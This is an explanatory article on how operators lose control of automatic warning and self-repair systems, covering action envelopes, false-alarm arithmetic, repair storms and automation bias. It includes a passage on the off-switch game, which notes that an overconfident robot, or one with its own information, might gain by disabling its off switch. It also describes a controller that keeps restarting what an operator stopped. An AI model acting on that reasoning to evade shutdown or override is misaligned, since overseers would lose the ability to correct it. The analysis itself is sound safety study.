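# Loss of human control over automatic early-warning and self-repair systems in products and industrial processes

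## What automatic warning and repair systems do, and what it means to lose control of one

An automatic warning-and-repair system is software, built into a product or an industrial process, that detects signs of failure and raises a warning. Many of these systems also identify the faulty part (self-diagnosis) and correct the fault (self-repair, or "self-healing"). A car's check-engine light only warns the driver. Some data-centre software detects a crashed program and restarts it, often before anyone has looked at the problem. The people responsible for supervising such a system are its operators, and how many of the decisions they make varies a lot from one system to the next.

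### One pump, from sensor to repair

Suppose a pump circulates cooling water through a chemical plant, with a second pump on standby. The pump and its figures are fictional, but its warning and repair system follows steps close to those that *The Case for Software Health Management* (Srivastava and Schumann, 2011) describes for aircraft and other complex machines: detect the problem, diagnose it, predict how long the part will last, and respond.

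The loop starts with sensors for bearing vibration, oil pressure, temperature and shaft speed. People chose what to measure and how often long before anything went wrong. That choice matters because no later step can recover what no sensor recorded. An engineer can also still walk over and listen to the pump.

Software then turns the readings into an anomaly score, a number for how unusual they are. The simplest version counts standard deviations:

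$$z = \frac{x - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $x$ is the current reading, $\mu$ is the average for a healthy pump, and $\sigma$ is the usual spread around that average. Suppose healthy vibration averages 2.0 mm/s with a spread of 0.2, and today's reading is 3.0. The score is 5, so if the alarm threshold is 4, the system raises a warning. The person who sets the threshold accepts some false alarms (warnings when nothing is wrong) in order to catch faults early.

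But if the plant runs the pump faster on hot days, and healthy vibration at that speed averages 2.9, the same reading scores only 0.5 and does not indicate a fault. Srivastava and Schumann say detection is difficult because the model of "normal" has to cover every mode in which the machine normally runs.

The software then diagnoses the fault. Vibration and low oil pressure each have many possible causes, but together they point to a worn bearing, which is the example Srivastava and Schumann use. They want the software to return a ranked list of causes with a confidence for each, so the pump's list might be worn bearing 80%, bent shaft 15% and broken sensor 5%. The broken sensor deserves more attention than its 5% suggests, because extra sensors do not always reveal whether the machine or the sensor is at fault, and the software may need a model of the whole machine to tell. An engineer can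 accept the top entry, ask for another measurement, or send someone to open the housing. The software may also estimate the bearing's remaining useful life, say three weeks.

Software cannot replace a bearing, so self-repair on a physical machine mostly means working around the fault. The system could slow the pump down, or switch to the standby pump and order the part. A person can choose between these options at the time, or write down in advance which repairs the system may carry out, with limits on their size, rate and reach. That list is the action envelope. For example, the plant might allow one switch to the standby pump per day, and none while the standby pump is under maintenance.

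Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations*, a survey of software that runs online services, put the same idea formally. Whatever action $a_t$ the system selects at time $t$ must satisfy

$$a_t \in A_t^{\text{allowed}}$$

where $A_t^{\text{allowed}}$ is the set of actions open to it without a new human decision. More evidence can make the diagnosis more certain, but it cannot enlarge the set.

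Execution is the step where the software sends commands to motors and valves. A person can control the confirm button, or at least a stop switch.

Then someone or something has to check the result, which is easy to do badly. Zhao and colleagues point out that a "success" message from the interface does not show that the service has recovered. In their example, a new software release slowly fills up a payment service's memory. A restart reduces the delays for a while but leaves the faulty release in place. Similarly, slowing the pump reduces its vibration, because even a healthy pump vibrates less at low speed, but the bearing is as worn as before. A proper check compares the new reading with healthy vibration at the new speed and confirms that enough cooling water still reaches the plant. If the check fails, the system can reverse the repair, try another one, or call the engineer.

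### Where the loop came from

In industry, scheduled maintenance means that a mechanic replaces a part after a set time, whatever its condition. Condition-based maintenance uses sensors to track the part's condition, so the mechanic acts only when needed. Srivastava and Schumann argue that this can save money without reducing safety, since it avoids unnecessary maintenance.

The computing half has a clearer starting date, March 2001, when Paul Horn, IBM's head of research, proposed "autonomic computing", named after the part of the nervous system that regulates heart rate and body temperature without conscious effort. That October IBM warned in a manifesto that software was becoming too complex for people to manage. *The Vision of Autonomic Computing* (Kephart and Chess, 2003), by two IBM researchers, gave the idea its standard form. Software called the autonomic manager controls a "managed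 element", which could be a printer, a database or a whole business. It repeats four steps (monitor, analyse, plan, execute), which all use a shared store of knowledge. The pump's loop is the same, except that it has a separate step for the check afterwards.

Kephart and Chess give the example of an accounting system that installs five new modules. Minutes later, automatic tests find wrong output in three of them, and the system immediately goes back to the old version. Another component reads the log files to identify which of the three caused the problem, then sends a report to a human developer, who fixes the bug. Kephart and Chess expected software to take over more of this work in stages. It would first only collect information, then advise, and then, as the technologies improved "and our faith in them grows", people would let it make and act on lower-level decisions.

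Eight years later, Srivastava and Schumann at NASA's Ames Research Center asked why engines had health monitoring and software did not. Rigorously tested software still fails under conditions its designers did not foresee, so they wanted it monitored in operation too. They argued for a new field but reported no trial of it. They said such monitoring might not have prevented the accidents they listed.

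The newest systems put a language model inside the loop. Zhao and colleagues treat these systems as an extension of IBM's four steps. They stress that the older software followed the same path for every incident, whereas the newer kind can choose its next measurement based on the last one.

### How much the system may do alone

Zhao and colleagues sort systems into five authority levels, based on the strongest action a system takes without a new human decision. They wrote the scale for online services, but it also fits machinery fairly well. The last column of the table applies it to the pump.

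| Level | What the system may do | What the human must do | On the pump |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0, offline analytic | Score, classify or rank the data it receives | Interpret the result and act on it | Computes a vibration score of 5 |
| L1, copilot | Retrieve, summarise, explain and recommend | Select the evidence and carry out every action | Recommends the standby pump |
| L2, read-only investigator | Run its own series of queries | Approve the conclusions and every change | Pulls last month's oil-pressure records unprompted |
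| L3, supervised operator | Prepare or carry out a limited action that a person has explicitly approved | Authorise the action | Switches pumps when the engineer confirms |
| L4, bounded closed loop | Detect, investigate and carry out reversible repairs from a pre-approved set | Write the policy and review exceptions | Switches pumps and logs it |

By design, a system's sophistication does not affect its level on the scale. An advanced diagnostic program that can only read data is at L2, below a simple controller that is allowed to make one pre-approved repair. Most of the 22 language-model systems that Zhao and colleagues audited could not change anything.

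The big step is from L3 to L4. Up to L3, a person decides each case, such as what to do about a particular pump on a particular day, while at L4 the person decides all such cases in advance and is told about the exceptions. Zhao and colleagues therefore ask for more safeguards at L4: an action envelope, a trial of each change on a small part of the system first, a test of the result, and a kill switch. They would also make promotion reversible, so that the system goes back to monitoring without acting if it starts attempting actions outside its envelope or if the data it receives changes. These are engineering requirements, separate from legal duties of oversight.

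Kephart and Chess warned early on that self-managing systems would greatly reduce human error but also "greatly magnify the consequences" of any mistake people made in specifying the goals. Such a mistake would be hard to trace because a policy affects the machine only indirectly. An engineer can restart a single pump that was switched off by mistake, but may not discover for weeks that the policy for four hundred pumps contains the wrong limit.

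IBM's original argument for moving up the scale rested on staffing and complexity. Ganek and Corbi (2003), in IBM's own journal, described systems that needed more and more skilled people to install, operate, tune and maintain them. Kephart and Chess added that a serious customer problem could occupy a team of programmers for several weeks, and that sometimes the fault disappeared before anyone had explained it. They also expected demands on large connected systems to change faster than any staff could respond. Alerts add to the workload. Zhao and colleagues note that a single fault can set off alerts in many interdependent components, so somebody has to group the alerts before anyone can look for the cause. A team that cannot read all its alerts has good reason to automate the sorting first and the routine repairs later.

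These reasons are plausible, but Kephart and Chess offer no measurements to support them, and their employer had a commercial interest in the remedy. The reasons also apply to some faults more than others. An engineer has plenty of time to deal with a bearing that has three weeks left, so speed doesn't justify L4 there. A sudden loss of oil pressure might leave only seconds. It would make sense to put that one shutdown at L4 and keep the rest of the pump at L1. Zhao and colleagues expect roughly this arrangement more generally, with many narrow envelopes and no single system that has authority over everything.

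### Four ways to lose control

A system can malfunction without anyone losing control of it. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026), which applies engineering hazard analysis to AI developers, examines four ways in which a control loop can end in a hazard. In the pump example, the software could get correct readings but switch to a standby pump that has been disassembled. A broken sensor could lead it to shut down a working pump. It could send the right command but the valve doesn't open. Or the valve could open and the standby pump start, but the water still doesn't flow. In each case, an operator who sees what has happened, understands it in time and can step in still has control of the system.

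Loss of control, as a working definition, begins when one of those abilities goes. It takes four forms:

- Operators cannot see what the system is doing. On Northwest Flight 255 the warning system had no power, and no takeoff alarm sounded although the wing flaps were still retracted.
- Operators cannot judge its output in time. In 1999 a faulty collision-avoidance unit ordered a Korean Air cargo pilot to climb away from an aircraft that did not exist; in cloud and without air traffic control he could not check, and he climbed towards a real one.
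- Operators cannot stop the system or undo what it did. Soon after landing on Mars, the rover Spirit fell into a loop of more than 60 restarts a day, which made any operation impossible until a software patch fixed it.
- Operators cannot, in practice, decline a warning. A plant demands a written justification from any engineer who overrules the software, and nothing from one who obeys it.

The first three are real cases, which Srivastava and Schumann retell from earlier accounts. The fourth is an illustration, though some evidence supports the mechanism. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct an AI system's wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort. The review classes this as automation bias, the tendency to follow an automatic system's output even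 when other evidence contradicts it.

People who can decline a warning may still decline the wrong ones. Srivastava and Schumann also recount how operators of the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, ignored its warnings and went on giving patients dangerous doses. The operators had control in the fourth sense but used it very badly. The definition covers only whether people can still intervene, not whether they do it well.

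The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines loss of control much more narrowly, as one or more general-purpose AI systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". Spirit doesn't meet this definition because its software was not general-purpose AI and its engineers regained control. The report concentrates on what it calls active loss of control, in which AI systems undermine oversight, rather than passive loss, in which people rely on AI so heavily that they gradually lose control. The fourth form is close to passive loss. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes both kinds, but it too requires that there be no clear path to regaining control.

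*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts the narrow definition because it restricts the subject to catastrophic cases, which need a different kind of emergency response. That definition would leave almost nothing to study in pumps, power grids and cloud services. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) offers a broader starting point. It defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and concludes that people can lose control to systems far below superintelligence. A machine that causes enough disruption can make people lose control even if it doesn't gain control itself.

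They also treat control as relative to a person and a level, so the same event can be a loss of control for one person and not for another. The technician may have lost all control of pump one while the plant manager, with a standby pump running, still has the cooling water she wants.

The broader definition puts a dead alarm and a runaway AI under one name, so people may stop taking the name seriously. Treating severity as a separate question partly addresses this problem. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* does this with a scale that runs up to a fifth level, where corrective measures no longer work. It also predicts that loss of control will emerge gradually more often than all at once. Milder cases are worth recording for their own sake and, if that prediction is right, because some severe cases may start out looking like them. For each case, it helps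 to ask which of the four abilities failed, for whom, for how long, and what it took to get it back.

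## The theory of false alarms, runaway repairs and human approval

People can lose control of a warning-and-repair system even when the software works as designed and the operators are competent. Simple arithmetic explains several ways this happens. The machines, prices and error rates in the examples below are illustrative unless a source is named.

### Most warnings of a rare fault are wrong

Suppose a company runs 10,000 machines, 10 of which will fail this week. A detector catches 90% of the machines that are about to fail and wrongly flags 1% of the healthy ones. So it flags 9 of the 10 failing machines, but it also flags about 100 of the 9,990 healthy ones. Its precision (the share of its warnings that are correct) is 9 out of about 109, or about 8%.

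Bayes' theorem gives the general version:

$$P(\text{fault}\mid\text{warning}) = \frac{d\,b}{d\,b + f\,(1-b)}$$

Here $b$ is the share of machines that will fail (the base rate, 0.001), $d$ is the share of failing machines that the detector catches (0.9), and $f$ is the share of healthy machines that it flags (0.01).

People tend to consider $d$ and $f$ but forget $b$, which is called the base-rate fallacy. *The Base-Rate Fallacy* (Axelsson, 2000) gives a medical example. If one person in 10,000 has a disease and a test for it is 99% accurate, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill.

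Axelsson was writing about software that looks for intruders in computer networks. In an earlier version of the paper, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) argued that the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor for such a detector. The same is true of the detector for failing machines. Catching all ten failing machines would raise its precision only from 8% to 9%, while still missing one but flagging a tenth as many healthy machines would raise it to 47%.

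| Set-up | Correct warnings | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detector | 9 | 100 | 8% |
| One detector that misses nothing | 10 | 100 | 9% |
| One detector with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% | 9 | 10 | 47% |
| Two detectors with independent errors, both must agree | 8.1 | 1 | 89% |
| Two detectors, half of the false alarms come from a shared sensor | 8.1 | 50 | 14% |
| Two detectors that make all the same errors | 9 | 100 | 8% |

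A false-alarm rate of 0.1% is hard to reach. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) reports that most newer network detectors still flag around 1% of harmless cases, and only rare exceptions get down to 0.1%. Detectors for machine parts such as bearings may do better, because they don't have to catch intruders who are trying to look normal. But *Addressing the Pitfalls of Image-Based Structural Health Monitoring* (2024) warns that the base-rate fallacy affects any detector of rare events, including software that looks for structural damage in images.

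Test results can hide the problem, because test data often contain a far higher share of faults than real operation does. *Evaluating Anomaly Detectors for Simulated Highly Imbalanced Industrial Classification Problems* (2026) lists a plant-fault dataset of 672,530 examples, 30% of them anomalies. On data like that, the detector in the example would have a precision of 97%. A buyer who saw only that figure would be surprised by how many of the same detector's alarms were false in real use.

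Adding sensors makes false alarms more common. If each sensor has a 5% chance of a false alarm, a machine with one sensor has a 5% chance of at least one. With 100 independent sensors, the chance is over 99%. *Scalable Architecture for Anomaly Detection and Visualization in Power Generating Assets* (2017) considers two remedies. The first limits the chance of even a single false alarm across all the sensors, but it is so strict that the system misses many real faults. The second, which the paper favors, limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of warnings that are wrong. A false discovery rate of 10% corresponds to an average precision of 90%.

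Another remedy is to add a second detector that makes different mistakes. If the system raises a warning only when both detectors report a fault, and their errors are independent, the second detector eliminates 99 of the 100 false alarms. It also rejects one in ten of the real faults that the first detector finds, so the pair catches 8.1 failing machines instead of 9. Precision rises to 89%.

The benefit of a second detector depends on its false alarms being independent of the first's. If both programs read the same vibration sensor and a loose mounting makes it shake, both will report a worn bearing, however different their software is. If every false alarm has a shared cause like this, the second detector adds nothing, and even if only half of them do, precision reaches just 14%. An oil-pressure gauge or an engineer with a torch would be a better second detector than a more sophisticated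 program reading the same sensor.

The calculation also assumes that all machines are equally likely to fail and that all warnings are equally strong, and neither is usually true. If one in a hundred of the oldest machines fails each week, a warning about one of them is right about 48% of the time. A vibration score far above the threshold is also stronger evidence of failure than one just above it, which is a reason to prefer detectors that give a score rather than only a yes or no.

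### When a repair is worth making

A company should sometimes act on a warning that is probably wrong. Let $p$ be the probability that the machine has the fault, $C$ the cost of a needless repair, and $L$ the net loss that a needed repair averts (the damage from the failure minus the cost of the repair). Repairing gains $L$ with probability $p$ and loses $C$ with probability $1-p$, so it is worth doing when

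$$pL > (1-p)\,C \quad\text{or, rearranged,}\quad p > \frac{C}{C+L}$$

This is a case of the rule in Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*: choose the option with the lowest expected cost.

Say a needed repair averts a loss of $20,000. If a needless one costs $1,000, the threshold is about 5%, so the company should act on its warnings, 8% of which are correct. Each week it would save $180,000 on the nine machines that needed the repair and waste $100,000 on the others. If a needless repair costs $5,000, the threshold is 20%, and acting on every warning would waste $500,000 a week to save the same $180,000. With the second, independent detector, the company would save $162,000 a week and waste about $5,000.

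How likely a warning must be to be right before it justifies a response depends on the response, so the same warning can justify a cheap one but not an expensive one. According to *Anomaly Detection Based on Indicators Aggregation* (2014), a false alarm about an aircraft engine can cause anything from a needless inspection to the needless removal of the engine. A warning with an 8% chance of being right might be enough to justify looking inside the engine but not removing it.

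*Safe Remediation as Risk-Constrained Intervention Decision in Microservice Systems* (Dai, Yan and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to software made of many small services. It compares restarting a database with clearing a cache, a store of temporary copies. Both repairs might have a 70% chance of working, but the restart has a "blast radius" (how far its effects spread) of 0.70 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.10 for clearing the cache. The restart is also much harder to undo. The system described in the paper checks the spread, the reversibility and its own uncertainty separately, and rejects a repair that is too risky on any one of them.

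The system was tested by injecting faults into a 41-service practice application. A fixed repair manual, which always acted, worsened or failed to fix 18% of incidents. The system reduced that to 11%, partly by passing 36.5% of its decisions to a person. These results come from a test bench, so they don't show how large the benefit would be in a real company.

The rule also assumes that a needed repair works. If it works only with probability $q$, and a failed repair costs as much as a needless one, the rule should use $pq$ instead of $p$. For example, if a diagnosis is 89% certain and the repair works 70% of the time, the rule should use 62%.

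$C$ and $L$ may change from one repair to the next, which is a harder problem. Switching to the standby pump has a low $C$ the first time, but if a second fault appears the same day, there may be no standby left. Different people may also bear $C$ and $L$. A maintenance manager whose budget covers needless repairs, but not the damage from failures, has a reason to set the threshold too high. All of this depends on knowing $p$, which gets harder once the system acts on its own warnings.

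### What nobody learns once every warning leads to a repair

If the system repairs all 109 machines automatically, the 9 that were about to fail don't fail, and neither do the 100 healthy ones. The maintenance log shows 109 repairs and 109 working machines, so nobody can tell from it which repairs were necessary. A check after the repair, like the one at the end of the pump's loop, doesn't help, because a healthy machine passes it both before and after.

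The company can still learn something from the machines that the detector doesn't flag. The detector misses one failing machine in ten, so the company sees about one failure a week. If the detector stopped working and flagged 109 machines at random, the company would see about ten. But it can't learn anything about false alarms from the failures, because the record would be the same whether the detector flagged only nine failing machines or those nine plus a thousand healthy ones. And people can recognize one failure a week as good only if they remember that there used to be ten. After several years of automatic repairs, with newer machines and different workloads, nobody knows how many failures there would be without the repairs.

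The problem gets worse if the software learns from this log and counts every repair as a confirmed fault. It would then calculate that 109 machines in 10,000 fail each week, about eleven times the true rate. Using that base rate in Bayes' theorem, it would calculate a 50% chance that a new warning is right, when the true figure is still 8%. Because 50% exceeds even the 20% threshold, the software would carry out repairs that lose money and then log them as further confirmed faults.

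A milder version of this problem existed before automatic repair. *Anomaly Detection Based on Indicators Aggregation* notes that scheduled engine maintenance tends to stop early signs of trouble from appearing, which is good for passengers but leaves fewer examples to learn from.

Dai and colleagues' repair system learns only from records of past decisions, because trying an untested repair could cause an outage. They can bound its rate of wrong repairs only if those records cover the situations it will later encounter, which they say nobody can verify in practice. Their records came from a simulated operator who chose at random a quarter of the time. Few real operators do that, so real logs would provide less evidence of what would have happened if someone had chosen differently.

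One remedy is for a mechanic to open the 109 removed bearings, or a random sample of them, and record which were worn. It would help to mix in bearings from machines that never triggered a warning, without telling the mechanic which are which, since healthy machines have some wear too. In the engine monitoring described above, human experts do a similar check before the repair by analysing every potential anomaly and confirming or rejecting it.

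Inspection after a repair can show that there was damage, but not that the repair was urgent. A worn bearing might have lasted another year. Some repairs also destroy the evidence. For example, restarting a program wipes its memory, so the system has to save a copy of the memory first.

Held-out cases deal with the first weakness. Each week the system picks 11 of the 109 flagged machines at random, leaves them unrepaired and records whether they fail. About one will. If a needless repair costs $1,000, skipping a tenth of the repairs loses a tenth of the weekly gain, or $8,000. The selection must be random because an engineer who chose the healthiest-looking machines would make the detector look worse than it is.

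After ten weeks the company would expect about 9 failures among 110 held-out machines, but chance alone could easily put the measured precision anywhere from 3% to 14%. That range includes the 5% threshold, so the company still couldn't tell whether the repairs were worth making. It would need about forty weeks to be reasonably sure. Holding out cases is indefensible when a failure could injure someone, as with a suspect brake on a train, so for faults like that inspection has to be enough.

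### Repairs that cause more repairs

So far a repair has affected only the machine it was meant for. But repairs also use things that other machines need. Shutting down one pump puts more load on the rest, and restarting one program takes processor time away from the programs next to it. Suppose that each repair causes $R$ further faults on average, and that the system repairs those too. Then 100 initial faults lead to

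$$100\,(1 + R + R^2 + \dots) = \frac{100}{1-R} \quad\text{faults in all, if } R < 1$$

At $R = 0.8$ the total is 500 faults. At 0.9 it is 1,000 and at 0.99 it is 10,000, so small changes in $R$ have a large effect on the total when $R$ is close to 1. At exactly 1, every round of repairs causes another 100 faults and the process never ends. Above 1, each round is larger than the last, and at 1.2 the tenth round of knock-on faults alone contains about 620. This is a repair storm, in which repairs overload the system and so cause further repairs.

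In real systems, $R$ varies with how much spare capacity is left, and a storm uses up that capacity. A short shock can therefore push $R$ above 1, and the repairs that follow can keep it there after the shock has passed.

In a metastable failure, a trigger pushes a system into a bad state, and a feedback loop keeps it there after the trigger is gone. Bronson and colleagues introduced the term in *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (2021). *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) explains why companies run systems that are vulnerable to this, using the example of a database that can answer 300 requests per second. With a cache that handles 90% of requests, the same database can support 3,000 per second. This saves a lot of database capacity, but if the cache fails, all 3,000 requests per second reach the database.

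The standard example is the retry storm. A retry, in which a program resends a request that got no answer, is about the simplest form of self-repair. In *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures*, Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026) simulate a server that can handle 35 requests per time step and normally receives 30. Programs retry any request that has gone unanswered for four steps.

The server can handle 35 requests per step and normally receives 30. Twenty unanswered requests, each retried every four steps, add five requests per step and use up the spare capacity. If a surge leaves 40 unanswered, their retries add ten per step, so the server receives 40 requests per step and the backlog keeps growing after the surge ends. The server also wastes time on retries of requests it has already answered. In the simulation, a short surge did no lasting harm, but a longer one made the backlog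 grow without limit.

A system is more vulnerable the closer it runs to its limit. With a normal load of 20 requests per step instead of 30, the same server would tolerate about 60 unanswered requests instead of 20. Huang and colleagues likewise describe degrees of vulnerability, which depend on the load and on the size and length of the shock. They found that retries sustained more than half of the metastable failures they collected from public incident reports, including several outages at Amazon Web Services.

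Brooker (2021), an Amazon engineer writing on his blog, thought the paper by Bronson and colleagues was important but overstated its novelty, since people who work on control systems, health care and operations research already knew about such problems. He has a point, and it suggests that the mechanism isn't specific to computers, which makes the idea more useful here. Farahbakhsh and colleagues retell a partly physical case. The air conditioning in a data centre failed and a computer overheated, so a thermal manager put it to sleep. The software that distributes the work then treated the sleeping computer as idle and gave it more work, which kept it hot.

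In that case each program did its own job properly. Farahbakhsh and colleagues argue that this is typical of metastable failures, in which each component acts to restore its own stability and destabilises another. They disagree with earlier work that treats overload as the essence of these failures, because some of them look quite different from overload.

The main case comes from an internal incident report of a large, unnamed gaming platform. A program called a cluster manager had to keep a minimum number of servers active. Each active server regularly sent it a short "heartbeat" message. If a server's heartbeats stopped, the manager put that server to sleep and woke up an idle one to replace it.

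Then some servers crashed. The remaining ones had to do more work and became too busy to send heartbeats, so the manager put them to sleep as well. Putting a server to sleep was almost instant, but waking one took much longer. By the time the replacements were ready, most of the old servers were asleep, and the replacements were overloaded in turn. The number of active servers kept rising and falling even after the crashed servers had recovered.

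The repair is simple once the cause is known. Farahbakhsh and colleagues designed a manager that wakes the replacement first and puts the old server to sleep only after a delay, which must be longer than the wake-up time plus one heartbeat timeout. They prove that this version returns to the required number of servers after any temporary wave of crashes. The proof assumes that servers stop being overloaded as soon as enough of them are active. They also worked with a model of the platform's system and did not change the real one. The same order would make sense for the cooling pump. Unless its bearing is about to seize, the suspect pump should keep running until the standby pump delivers water.

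Two suggested remedies for retry storms are to have programs wait longer after each failed attempt, or to have the server answer new requests before retries. But published reports repeatedly describe engineers taking drastic measures, such as restarting the whole system, once a storm is under way. If an operator fixes only the original trigger, the storm continues, and the operator may conclude that the diagnosis was wrong.

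The constant-$R$ model can't predict when a particular system will tip into runaway failure. It also ignores time, and it lets faults multiply forever even though a company has a limited number of machines. Researchers are working on better predictions. *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (2025) examines which queue sizes, request rates and retry rules allow a storm. In *Analyzing Metastable Failures*, Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues (2025) combine queueing theory with simulations so that engineers can estimate when a service is vulnerable.

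In the meantime a company can limit the rate of repairs without knowing $R$. If the action envelope allows ten repairs an hour and $R$ is 1.2, the repairs cause at most 12 new faults an hour on average. The backlog still grows, but slowly enough for someone to notice and switch the repairs off. However, the limit also delays repairs when a hundred machines really do need them.

### When it pays to ask a person

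Requiring human approval for each repair would also slow down a storm of repairs. But approval is meant to improve the decisions, and it does so only under certain conditions. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) worked out some of these conditions in *The Off-Switch Game*, using a simple game between a robot and a human.

A robot is considering an action and doesn't know how good it would be for the human. It can go ahead without asking, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for the human to allow the action or switch the robot off. Switching off is worth zero to both. The robot wants whatever is best for the human, and the human knows what the action is worth.

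Suppose the action is a repair that is worth +10 with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1. If the system goes ahead unasked, the expected value is

$$0.9 \times 10 - 0.1 \times 20 = 7$$

If the system asks a human who never makes a mistake, the human allows the good repairs and blocks the bad ones, so the value is 9, which is 2 more than without asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a perfectly rational human, the robot never does better by not asking, and that asking is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. The robot therefore has a reason not to disable its off switch, even if nobody programs it to obey.

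Now suppose the human makes the wrong choice at rate $e$, blocking some good repairs and allowing some bad ones. The value of asking becomes

$$0.9 \times 10 \times (1-e) - 0.1 \times 20 \times e = 9 - 11e$$

This is more than 7 only while $e$ is below $2/11$, or about 18%. If waiting for an answer reduces the value by 1, the limit drops to 9%. If waiting reduces it by 2 or more, asking never yields more than 7, even when the human is always right.

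The limit also drops as the software gets better. If the repair is good 99% of the time instead of 90%, going ahead is worth 9.7 and asking is worth $9.9 - 10.1e$, so the human may err in only 2% of cases. A system that is nearly always right gains very little from asking, and one that overestimates its accuracy will calculate a similarly small gain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also conclude that an agent that is overconfident in its own judgement will be hard to correct. In their example of when not to ask, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not give the toddler an off switch. But a designer can't solve the problem of overconfidence by making the system unsure about everything, because then it does little useful work.

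Human approval can also be a poor filter for weak warnings. With the same payoffs and the single detector's 8% precision, acting without approval would be much worse than ignoring the warning, so asking should be compared with ignoring. Asking is better only if the human errs in less than about 4% of cases. Even a careful operator will approve some needless repairs when there are so many to reject.

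A single error rate doesn't show which mistakes people make. An operator who approves every repair is wrong only when the repair is bad, which is 10% of the time and well below the limit of 18%. But because her approval never changes what happens, asking her is worth exactly 7, the same as not asking, and less if the delay does any harm. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make the general point that asking can't beat the better of acting and switching off if the human's answer is unrelated to how good the action is.

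The analysis also covers a human who makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Under its formula, someone who blocks 12% of the good repairs in this example would allow only 2% of the bad ones, because a bad repair matters twice as much as a good one. Asking for approval would then be worth about 7.9. Experiments are needed to test whether real operators behave like this.

When the off-switch game is applied to repairs, its most doubtful assumption is that the human knows what the action is worth. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) makes this explicit by letting Nature draw the value first and show it only to the human. That is reasonable if the uncertainty is about what the human wants. But a cooling pump's operator and its software have the same goal, cold water, and the uncertainty is about whether the bearing is worn. An engineer who sees only the software's own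 summary has no better information than the software. Her approval is useful when she has information that the software lacks, for instance that a mechanic took the standby pump apart this morning.

The game has only one round, and the human is the robot's only source of information about the value of the action. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that if the robot had other sources, it might do better to disable the off switch, learn the action's value for itself and then decide. They also find that encouraging the robot to wait has greater drawbacks when it has more actions to choose from. This matters for repair software, which may have dozens of possible actions.

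Approval also takes up people's time, and the system built by Dai and colleagues accounts for this. When the engineers on duty are overloaded and the diagnosis looks clear, it requests approval less often and acts on its own more. This is sensible under the formula, because busy people take longer to answer and probably make more mistakes. One of the methods they compared it with passed half of its decisions to a person and still made more wrong repairs. But engineers are busiest during a large incident, when repairs are most likely to interfere with each other. The system would then be most independent when a repair storm is most likely, so it still needs a limit on the number of repairs.

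### A controller that restarts whatever an operator stops

Most repair software doesn't calculate whether to obey anyone. A simple controller might keep ten copies of a program running by counting them every few seconds and starting a new one if there are fewer than ten. If one copy begins to delete customers' files and an operator stops it, the controller counts nine and starts another. If the controller takes ten seconds to replace the faulty program and the operator stops it once a minute, it still runs for 50 seconds of every minute.

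This can happen even if the controller doesn't resist being switched off. It detects only that a copy is missing, so it can't distinguish an operator's decision from a crash. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues draw a similar distinction between a robot switched off by a human and one struck by lightning. Only the human's decision carries information about whether the robot should be running.

The operator can usually solve the problem by changing the target from ten to zero or by pausing the controller. This works if she knows the controller exists and has permission to change it, and if no second controller restores the first one's settings. Any of these conditions can fail during an incident at night. A safer design makes the stop button record an instruction that keeps the program off until somebody turns it back on. The drawback is that a program stopped by mistake also stays off.

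## Experiments on people who supervise automatic systems

In the off-switch calculation, the human's error rate is assumed to be known. Psychologists have spent decades measuring how often people make mistakes when they supervise automatic systems, and what makes them do worse. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper about industrial plants, set out many of the claims that these experiments test.

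### What Bainbridge predicted

Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, began with how engineers decide what to automate. A designer who thinks operators are unreliable will automate as much as possible. The operators are left with the tasks that the designer couldn't work out how to automate, which are often the hardest.

Operators who supervise automatic systems lose practice at controlling the process by hand. Bainbridge cites studies in which experienced operators changed a plant's output with a few adjustments and the process moved smoothly to its new level, while under inexperienced operators it swung back and forth around the target. Skills fade without use, so someone who has watched a plant run itself for years may handle it like a beginner. Yet she needs more skill than usual, because she takes over only when something has already gone wrong.

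An operator needs to know what the plant is doing when she takes over. According to Bainbridge, manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for the process. Someone who has to take over an automated plant in an emergency doesn't have that time.

Even a highly motivated person can't keep watch for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. The system therefore needs an alarm, and somebody has to notice if the alarm stops working. Making operators keep a log doesn't guarantee that they will notice, since people can write down numbers without registering what they are. Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it. If software speeds up a worn cooling pump to keep the water flowing, the flow looks normal until the pump can't go any faster.

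Bainbridge's paper presents an argument but no experiment. Researchers can test one implication of the argument, that more automation should improve results while the automation works and worsen them when it fails and a person has to take over.

### When the software starts choosing the action

Researchers call this trade-off the lumberjack effect, after the saying that taller trees fall harder. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020) defend a 2014 meta-analysis by three of them and another colleague. It combined 18 experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation. At a low degree, the software might only collect and highlight readings. At higher degrees, it might diagnose the problem, recommend a response or carry it out.

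The experiments used very different tasks, so the researchers ranked the results within each experiment and calculated Kendall's tau, which measures how well two rankings agree. A tau of +1 means that the result rose with every increase in automation, −1 means that it fell with every increase, and 0 means no consistent pattern.

| Measure | Number of experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
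| Performance by hand after the automation failed | 9 | −0.34 |
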